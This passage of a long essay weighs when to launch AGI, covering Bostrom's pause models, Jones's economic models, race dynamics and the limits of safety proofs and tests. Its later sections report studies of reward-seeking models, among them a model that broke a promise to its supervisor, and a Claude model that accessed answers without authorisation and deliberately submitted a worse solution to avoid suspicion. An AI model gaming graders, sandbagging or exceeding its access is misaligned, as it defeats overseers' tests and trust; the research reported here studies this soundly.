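| People are also averse to risk | 8.4 years | 20.6 percent |

The changes partly cancel out, which Bostrom takes as a sign that his result is robust. It is robust for moderate rates of progress, but when progress is 1 percent a year, adding the 3 percent discount lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years.

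A better future justifies hurrying only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the team in this example should still wait about three and a half years, until the risk was down to 34 percent. People would want the best chance of living to enjoy it, and at first an extra year of work improves that chance by more than the year's deaths reduce it.

### Why a pause is worth most once the system exists

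In the models so far, safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks the rate will jump when researchers have a working AGI to study. Until then, they have to work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have an AGI, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. He expects this "safety windfall" to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems.

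In one of his scenarios, an AGI is ready today and safety work goes through four stages. The table shows what happens to a risk that starts at 50 percent. The last column applies the earlier formulas to each stage, leaving out risk aversion.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage | Keep waiting if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70 percent | 35 percent | 3 percent |
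| Second | 1 year | 25 percent | 26 percent | 12 percent |
| Third | 5 years | 5 percent | 20 percent | 37 percent |
| Fourth | No limit | 2 percent | Keeps falling | 53 percent |

When the second stage ends, the risk is 26 percent. That is too high to launch while progress is fast but low enough once progress slows, so the team should launch then, after 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it is 80 percent or more, the best pause is 6.3 years. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's model have these lengths because they end when a stage ends. The lengths are therefore only as precise as his guesses about how long each stage lasts.

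He also lets the team choose how fast to reach AGI. Suppose reaching AGI would normally take five years, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year during that time. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to skip those five years if possible and still pause for 1.3 years before launching. The risk is then 26 percent instead of 20, but the launch comes five years sooner. If the starting risk is 80 percent, the team shouldn't speed up at all.

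This is the calculation behind Bostrom's advice to move quickly to AGI and then slow down. The first months of a pause are so valuable because of the windfall, but the case for keeping the pause short again depends on counting only existing people. With the same four stages and a 0.1 percent background hazard, Binder's rule would continue the pause until the risk is below 5 percent, which takes almost 80 years.

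The best pause also depends on the death rate. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for an 80 percent starting risk would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. If medicine instead reduced the death rate to that of healthy young adults, the best pause would be 18 years, or about 34 if people also discounted the future at half the usual rate.

### Waiting for test results

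A team can also use a pause to learn how dangerous its system is. In Bostrom's last model, the team doesn't know the starting risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, the team tests the system. The system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 60 percent chance of passing.

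Even such a crude test should change the team's estimate of the risk. The first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50 percent to 40 percent. The team should lower its estimate to about 24 percent if the system passes, because a system that passes is more likely to be one of the safer ones, and raise it to about 64 percent if the system fails.

The team therefore needs a policy that depends on the results, rather than a fixed date. In the four-stage scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that starts at 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99 percent. The second system still has a risk of about 38 percent by then, which existing people should accept on Bostrom's assumptions.

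Testing doesn't always make the launch safer. In this scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. But in a similar scenario with faster progress in the third stage, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Existing people gain in both cases, because the team can respond to good results by ending a wait during which people were dying. On the impersonal view, the team in the second scenario would be using its tests to take more risk.

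The gains from testing are small, at most about 4 percent in Bostrom's measure of value, partly because the tests are infrequent and inaccurate. In the model, a dangerous system never behaves well just to pass a test. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans based on the results.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI by how much people can consume. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asked how much extinction risk faster growth could justify.

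In his first model, society uses an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. When society stops, people keep the consumption they have reached. They should continue as long as

value of a year of life ≤ growth rate / yearly risk,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and people consume about $40,000, so Jones uses a value of 6. The right-hand side is 10, so society should use the AI until people have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

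How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, the value of life rises slowly. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times today's, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. Jones prefers a second assumption, under which satisfaction approaches a ceiling however rich people become. On one standard version, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher than today's, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption.

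Jones's second model is closer to the launch decision. Society either adopts the AI, with a single chance of extinction, or never does. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| What the AI brings | Each doubling of income adds about the same | Satisfaction has a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35 percent | 5 percent |
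| 10 percent growth and lives of 200 years | 57 percent | 29 percent |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93 percent | 7 percent |
| Unlimited consumption and lives of 200 years | 95 percent | 30 percent |

If satisfaction has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7 percent risk of extinction, while doubling the length of life justifies a far higher one. The gain from longer life and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life, so wealth doesn't have to make up for lost years. This supports Bostrom's focus on lifespans. It also means the case for taking large risks depends heavily on whether AGI would defeat ageing.

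If the AI in this model brings only wealth, caring more about the future (a lower discount rate) reduces the acceptable risk, as most people would expect. But if it also doubles lifespans, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk to about 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. The apparent conflict with Binder arises because Jones compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it, so refusing the gamble gives up those longer lives for good. If society could adopt the AI later at a lower risk, most of the argument for accepting such a high risk would disappear.

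Jones acknowledges this gap and writes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in a 2024 forum post about the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. He corrected the results in August 2025 because the code had returned choices that were better than nearby ones but not necessarily the best overall. In the corrected version, pausing is sometimes the best choice.

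Spending can also make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses the value people put on their own lives to estimate what they would pay for safety. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person in the United States, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending up to about 5 percent of national output a year, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of output a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is ignored.

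Bostrom's formula shows why this could be better than waiting. Suppose extra money doubled r in the first example, so that the risk fell by 19 percent a year instead of 10. The best wait would shrink from 9.4 to 7.5 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to 10 percent. Existing people would gain about 140 years of life expectancy. Humanity would also be safer, so the money would help whichever moral view is right.

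### One date

Among other simplifications, all these models treat launch as a single moment. Bostrom concedes that it may not be, but he expects the main trade-offs to carry over to a gradual process. Some do, but his advice to build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it assumes that the system is harmless until launch. If a finished system had a 5 percent chance each year of escaping and killing everyone while researchers studied it, that chance would count as a background hazard. Under Binder's rule, the acceptable risk would then be 33 percent, and the wait would fall from 38 years to about four. Such a danger is a reason to keep the pause short, but also not to build the system early.

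*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* accounts for the danger during development and arrives at a different order of work. It models a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. A regulator wants to keep the danger below a fixed ceiling every month and delay no milestone by more than a year. A pause at the end couldn't undo a breach of the ceiling in an earlier month.

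In the model's solution, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then follows the development path it would have followed anyway. It can do this because computing power keeps growing. If its supply quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for research that would have taken half of them a year earlier. It can use the rest for safety and for its customers. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under one version of this plan, the risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

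But learning first isn't always best. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also examines when a company should do its safety work, and notes that as computing power grows, a fixed share of it provides more. In the paper's scenario, a 5 percent share provides twice as much after six months. Early work protects more of the development period, while later work can use more computers and study better systems. Bostrom's advice gives nearly all the weight to the advantages of later work.

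### One known rate

The timing formulas require a value for r, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. In its scenario, the most advanced system without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17 months if every computer were used for safety research and progress matched the rate that fits the AI Futures Project's estimates. If progress were slower than 57 percent of that rate, no plan could both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

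A team that doesn't know r can learn about it while it waits. Suppose a 50 percent risk is equally likely to fall by 20 percent a year or by 1 percent. If a team serving existing people has to choose a launch date now, it should wait about six years. If it can tell after one year which rate is correct, it should launch then if progress is slow and wait until the seventh year if progress is fast. This raises average life expectancy by about 27 years, but it means launching at a risk of nearly 50 percent because the safety work has failed. Few people would want a team to follow that rule, and on the impersonal view it would be a terrible mistake.

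### One decision-maker

Bostrom writes as if someone could turn a knob to the best date, and then says that nobody has such a knob. A rival who might launch first can matter more than the choice of moral view. Suppose that only the first launch counts and that the rival's system has an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival launches at a rate of k a year, Binder's rule becomes

p* = (h + 0.8k) / (h + k + r).

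Bostrom's rule changes in the same way, with m₀ − m₁ in place of h above the line and m₀ in place of h below it. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the results are:

| Yearly rate at which the rival launches | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 9.4 years, launching at 19 percent risk | 38 years, launching at 0.9 percent |
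| 1 percent | 7.4 years, launching at 23 percent | 18 years, launching at 8 percent |
| 10 percent | 11 months, launching at 45 percent | 2.3 years, launching at 39 percent |

If a careless rival is close behind, people who disagree completely about the value of future generations should give the team similar advice. They would also gain far more from stopping the rival than from settling their disagreement, because both sides could then wait for a much safer launch.

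The rival may be making the same calculation. *Racing to the precipice* shows how a race leads teams to cut their precautions, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why even an enormous danger may not slow them down. Suppose two teams have systems with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If the first launch is safe, the team that made it gains 100 points and the other gains nothing, but in a catastrophe both lose 1,000. A team that launches first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120 points. If its rival launches first, it can expect −200. Each team is therefore 80 points better off launching first than letting its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither launched.

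Those 80 points would be the same if a catastrophe meant losing a million points, because the team faces that loss whoever launches. The paper calls this the cancellation effect. It also defines a "suicide region", the conditions under which teams launch even though they expect to lose by it, and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The effect depends on each team believing the other will launch anyway. If holding back made the rival hold back too, the choice would be between −120 and 0, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The paper cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that restraint can be stable before a race begins if each side fears a catastrophe more than it values being first. A single planner can use Bostrom's or Binder's formula to choose a date, but competing teams can do so only if each has reason to believe the others will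 wait too.

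## Whether safety can be shown before launch

The timing formulas depend on the probability of catastrophe and the rate of safety progress, and nobody has measured either. Physicists faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when some feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. They calculated an answer, and their method shows what a team with an unverified AGI would need.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

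At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing heat that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the discussions, took a train to see the physicist Arthur Compton. They also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans, by Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus (*The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*). According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that they needed more experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, then estimated that the chance was very low, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

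Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the full argument in a secret report the following year. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons cause the main loss by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists calculated the rates of gain and loss at a range of temperatures. The fire goes out if the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", stays above 1.

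Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that each fusion released as much energy as the most energetic reaction they thought likely, and in one version of the calculation they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched. Even then, energy losses always exceeded energy gains. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, however, to a minimum of "only about 1.6", according to the report's abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* At that point, the fire could have sustained itself only if nitrogen fused 60 percent more readily than they had assumed.

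That low point occurs above 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. The report added that in a very large fireball the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction anyway. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates with an accelerator built for the purpose. Wiescher and Langanke write that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

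This worked because the question was precise and the physics was largely known. "Ignite" had an exact meaning, that energy gains exceed losses. Only a few processes mattered, and when the physicists lacked a number, they knew that overestimating it was the safe error, so they could choose a value that was too high. They could also measure the missing number safely, a few nuclei at a time, because nitrogen behaves the same way in an accelerator as in a fireball.

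A team with an AGI has none of these advantages. The team has no equation for the point at which a system becomes dangerous and no list of the processes that matter. It often can't tell which assumption is the cautious one, since making a system more obedient could make it safer or could make it serve the wrong person. An AGI may also behave differently when it knows someone is testing it.

The bomb-makers were less careful than this account suggests. They ran the first test years before anyone measured the fusion rate. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that first test because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. The 1946 report ended by calling for more work because its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

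### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation tells us the risk only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates the risk of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

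One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

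Mistakes can occur in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, understood the theory. But their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Particle physics provides a closer parallel, because its critics feared the end of the world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. They estimated the chance at less than two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, more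 than a million times the risk they had estimated.

It did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived billions of years of natural collisions. But nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the mistake did no harm. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of a risk below 10^−40 for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

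The next table applies the formula to an AGI, assuming, as in the earlier examples, that the launch carries a 40 percent risk if the safety argument is flawed.

| Risk according to the argument | Chance that the argument is flawed | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 11.5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 2.1 percent |
| One in a billion | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| One in a billion | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent |

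Once an argument puts the risk well below 1 percent, a team gains almost nothing by lowering the figure further and a great deal by checking the argument for flaws. The less risk the team will accept, the more checking the argument needs. In the main example of the timing formulas, people now alive should accept a risk of up to 18.6 percent, and an argument with a one in three chance of being flawed could meet that limit. On the impersonal view, the limit was 0.9 percent, so the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 2 percent.

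Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument also pulls very high estimates towards the middle. If someone has an argument that the risk of doom is 99 percent, thinks the argument is 80 percent likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 30 percent, they should estimate it at about 85 percent. That is still far too high for almost any launch, but it leaves more room for safety work to matter.

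If a safety argument might be flawed, the best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the flaw. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three parts, each covering the possibility that the one before was wrong. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A safety case for an AGI could combine evidence from its behaviour, its internal workings and its training in the same way, but only if an unsafe system that passed one kind of check would not also pass the others.

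### What a proof would have to cover

Shane Legg, who argued for an imperfect attempt, also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI friendly. The blog Nintil connects this doubt with a theorem in Legg's doctoral thesis about programs that learn to predict sequences. Legg proved that a program able to learn very complex sequences must itself be complex, and that beyond a certain level of power, no one can identify such programs mathematically.

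The second result follows from the first. Suppose we could prove that some program was extremely powerful. A short search program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found one of this kind, and output the program that the proof was about. The search program would therefore be a short description of a powerful program. But powerful programs are complex, meaning they have no short description, so no such proof can exist.

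This theorem is about power, not safety. Legg sketched a similar proof against friendliness, but it turned out not to hold. A commenter on the Nintil post pointed out that even if nobody can prove that an AI is powerful, someone might prove that if it is powerful, it is also safe. MIRI researchers had already proved that certain idealised programs that can read each other's code will cooperate in a situation that normally rewards betrayal. The blog's author replied that such simple agents were far from a full AGI.

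More recent work tries to avoid Legg's obstacle. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach they called *guaranteed safe AI*. It requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof does not have to show that the AI is clever. A powerful but untrusted system can search for a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a simple program can then check the proof.

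This could work well for a narrow job. Engineers who want an AI to run a power grid can write down the permitted voltages and have good equations for the effect of opening a switch. An AGI that advises governments or does scientific research affects the world mainly through people, and nobody has good equations for how people behave. A proof that the system only sends text messages would not show that it is safe if the messages could persuade someone to build a weapon.

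A complete proof of safety would have to cover the AGI's own program, the computers it runs on, the ways it could change itself or create successors, and the effects of what it does. The program and the computers are the most promising to prove safe, because computers follow exact rules. Even there, a proof applies only as far as its model matches the real system. Cryptographers have proved codes secure using models that left out timing, and attackers have then recovered the keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them.

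AI systems can now write very large proofs that a computer checks line by line. This removes two old objections, that such proofs would take people too long to write and that they would contain mistakes. A proof checker catches the kind of error that the cryptographer described to Fox and Sotala, in which a published theorem turned out to be false. In the terms of *Probing the Improbable*, checking by computer makes the calculation almost certain to be right but leaves the theory and the model as doubtful as before. If the theory has a 95 percent chance of being adequate, the model 70 percent and the calculation 90 percent, the argument has a 60 percent chance of being sound, and a perfect calculation would raise this only to 67 percent.

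A proof of safety also requires a definition of "safe". Mathematicians checking a proof of a famous theorem already agree on what the theorem states, but there is no such agreement on what it means to leave humanity in control, and a proof checker will accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. AI could help draft definitions and search them for loopholes, but people would still have to decide whether the result was what they wanted. Bengio's theorem about dangerous predictors, discussed earlier, illustrates the current state of safety proofs. Its mathematics may be right, but its guarantee depends on two quantities that no one has measured.

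Sotala and Fox concluded that a real AGI would need ordinary safety measures as well, because no proof would cover the compromises its builders had to make. The commenter on the Nintil post also questioned whether people need a proof. We are confident that a laptop won't burst into flames, though nobody has proved it, and similar confidence in an AGI would be a great achievement. But we are confident in laptops because people have already used millions of them.

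### Models that behave well because someone is marking

Without a proof, a team has to rely on tests. The most troubling recent evidence about such tests comes from *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which an automated *grader* scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its makers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards good behaviour, both kinds of model behave well, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them.

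Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by training two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of computer code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If the first copy then uses that style 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap in the grader's favour is 60 percentage points. A model that ignored the grader and served the other authority would have a negative gap.

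The researchers trained these beliefs into the models because capable models often distrust what they read in a prompt. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. To check their method, they also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

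They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise, from about 300 trials for each figure:

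| Version of the model | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. If a tester had seen the late model only when it believed honesty would score well, it would have seemed much more honest than the early model. But the late model broke its promise almost ten times as often when it believed honesty would not score well.

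This doesn't show that models the public uses behave this way, because companies add safety training before release. The researchers also suspect that their documents made both versions somewhat more honest by mentioning honesty so often. But safety training uses graders too, and Højmark and colleagues argue that it may only teach such a model which behaviour is rewarded in certain settings, without changing its goals. Training can't penalise a motive that always produces the right answer.

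If so, a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a team thinks its system is equally likely to be sincere or a reward-seeker, and that a sincere system passes a safety test 95 percent of the time. If a reward-seeker passes half the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is sincere from 50 to 66 percent. If a reward-seeker passes as often as a sincere system, the chance stays at 50 percent however many tests the team runs.

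Repairing a system after each failure makes its safety harder to show before launch, because each repair gives the system another chance to learn what sets off alarms. In the discussion of Fox and Sotala's post, Yudkowsky said that alarms are useful because they can show a team early enough that its approach is unsafe and should be abandoned. He expected careless developers to correct whatever set off the alarm and announce that the AI was back on track.

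### Why a trait spreads

A team would be in a much better position if it could predict which motives training will produce. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses a simple model in which an AI is a mixture of possible behaviours. Each has a weight w, the share of the time the AI uses it, and earns an average reward r. If R is the average reward over the whole mixture, training changes the score that determines a behaviour's weight at the rate

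w × (r − R).

A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it earns more reward than the model's average. Suppose a model sincerely tries to help 90 percent of the time, earning a reward of 0.80, and seeks the grader's approval the other 10 percent, earning 0.90. The average is 0.81. Sincere helping earns slightly less than that, so it becomes less common despite scoring well, and reward-seeking becomes more common. If both earned the same, their shares would not change, and any existing reward-seeking would remain.

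In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they have checked it on several kinds of training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as aiming for whatever the grader rewards.

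If a company spreads a million practice attempts evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind is reinforced on 100,000 attempts. With 10,000 kinds of task, that habit is reinforced on only 100, while a strategy that works on every kind is still reinforced on all million. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a simpler model, found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at first. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of training environments in current practice at about a million.

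That is bad news about current training, but it is also the kind of progress that the bomb calculation depended on. With a theory that identifies which pressure produces a trait, developers know what to change, and they can test the theory's predictions on models too weak to do much harm. The theory does not yet give a probability of catastrophe, because it covers how common a trait becomes, not what a superintelligence with that trait would do.

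### Looking inside, and better news

Researchers can also look for signs of a motive in a model's internal activity, which may reveal things the model doesn't write down. A companion article by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports findings from Anthropic's *system cards*, which describe each model's abilities and risks. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

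Such monitors give a team evidence that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. They are better at finding thoughts that researchers already know how to recognise than thoughts nobody has described, and a count of 5 percent leaves out any cases the monitor missed. A case in the card for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, shows why missed cases matter. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

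Anthropic describes audits in which researchers search for situations that make models misbehave, and it calls its estimates of how often a behaviour occurs a rough ballpark. The researchers were looking for interesting failures and often fitted a scenario to one model, so another model may look better only because nobody found a scenario that would make it misbehave. A model may also act differently if it recognises the audit. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varies 12 features of a model's surroundings, six of which bear on the model's strategic interests, and measures how much each one affects unsanctioned behaviour. This helps to show why a model misbehaves, which is more useful than a raw count when the model will face new situations.

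A more encouraging result comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. The trained models also did better on several alignment tests outside those situations. If good traits spread this way, developers don't have to anticipate every situation a system will meet.

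In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment on a small open model with their own training data. After only 100 rounds of training, the model improved in subjects it had not practised and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. Results were much weaker with other models, possibly because the data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. These models may have learned what graders like rather than become better. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to a model before and after such training could help to show which happened.

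*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which developers give a model a character and later training rewards it for misbehaving. Earlier research had raised the fear that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour would make a model behave badly in general. In these experiments, extreme misbehaviour of that general kind never rose above 0.5 percent. Less reassuringly, some preferences from the first stage of training did not last. A preference about cheese mostly survived later training, but a preference for American options often faded, even when nothing in the later training opposed it. Developers would want to know in advance whether a model's concern for human life would last or fade.

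None of this evidence supports a figure near 99 percent or near zero. It shows that training can produce both good general traits and a habit of pleasing the grader, and that researchers can now measure that habit, at least in models that can't yet hide it well. It also shows that useful safety work is happening, but not how much each year of that work reduces the chance of catastrophe.

### What the experts' numbers mean

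People often turn to surveys when they have no measurement. Late in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About half of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 percent and the average was about 16 percent. A smaller group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent.

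The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The two groups were different people, but if researchers had a firm basis for their estimates, a change of wording would not have doubled them. The answers also don't give the probability of catastrophe that a team needs. Neither question specifies when the system is launched or how careful its builders are, and both include the chance that nobody ever builds a dangerous system. If that chance is one half, a 5 percent risk overall means a 10 percent risk if one is built.

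In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI risk gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with excellent records of forecasting world events gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but hardly anyone changed their estimates. Both exercises also predate today's systems. Individual researchers have since given estimates that range much higher, including Irving's 50 percent and Kokotajlo's estimates.

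*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large set of trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide. The paper argues that when someone must choose, waiting for better probabilities is one of the choices. That is a good reason to take a 5 percent estimate seriously as a warning, but the estimate is still too imprecise for a formula in which the difference between 5 and 50 percent decides whether to launch at once or wait nine years.

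### Theory first or system first

Fox and Sotala wanted researchers to work on theory and practical safeguards at the same time. Most others in the debate have prioritized one. Yudkowsky put theory first, while Goertzel and Legg expected to learn mainly from early systems. Nintil sided with Goertzel and Legg on the history, arguing that the Industrial Revolution began with tinkering and at first owed little to science. Bostrom's advice to build AGI quickly and then pause goes further, since it relies on studying the finished system.

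The reward-seeking study gives each side some support. It needed a real model and saved copies from its training, so nobody could have done it in 2008 or by theory alone. But testing only the early copy would have misled researchers, because its behaviour depended only slightly on what it thought the grader wanted, and the strong effect appeared later in the same run. Castle Bravo is a similar warning from a field with much better theory. By 1954 its designers had nine years of nuclear tests behind them, and they still left the most important reaction out of their calculations.

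Experiments with weaker systems are therefore useful to the extent that developers have a theory of which results will carry over. A team can test its theory before it has an AGI by using it to predict how the next model will fail, writing the predictions down before training starts, and checking whether they come true. A long run of correct predictions would be the best available evidence that the rate of safety progress is high. At present, developers more often discover a problem in a new model and explain it afterwards.

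The number of correct predictions the team needs in a row depends on the risk it will accept. A standard rule for someone with no other information is that after n successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(n + 2). If a wrong prediction meant a catastrophe, four correct ones would reduce the risk to 17 percent, just below the 18.6 percent that people now alive should accept in the main timing example. To get below the 0.9 percent limit of the impersonal view, the team would need 110 correct predictions, and nobody expects nearly that many generations of AI before AGI.

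The rule also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, but Yudkowsky denies that this is true of the first critical attempt. On the impersonal view, then, a record of successful experiments will not be enough. The team would also need a theory that explains why the experiments succeeded and why a more powerful system should be no different, much as the physics of nitrogen was the same in an accelerator as in the atmosphere.

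## How a delay could be arranged, and how it could backfire

A team needs time to develop and test such a theory, and it may not get that time unless somebody holds back the work that would otherwise overtake it. Bostrom considers three ways to do this: a leading developer can slow down while it is ahead, a government can temporarily ban further development, or countries can agree on a prohibition.

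### Three ways to buy time

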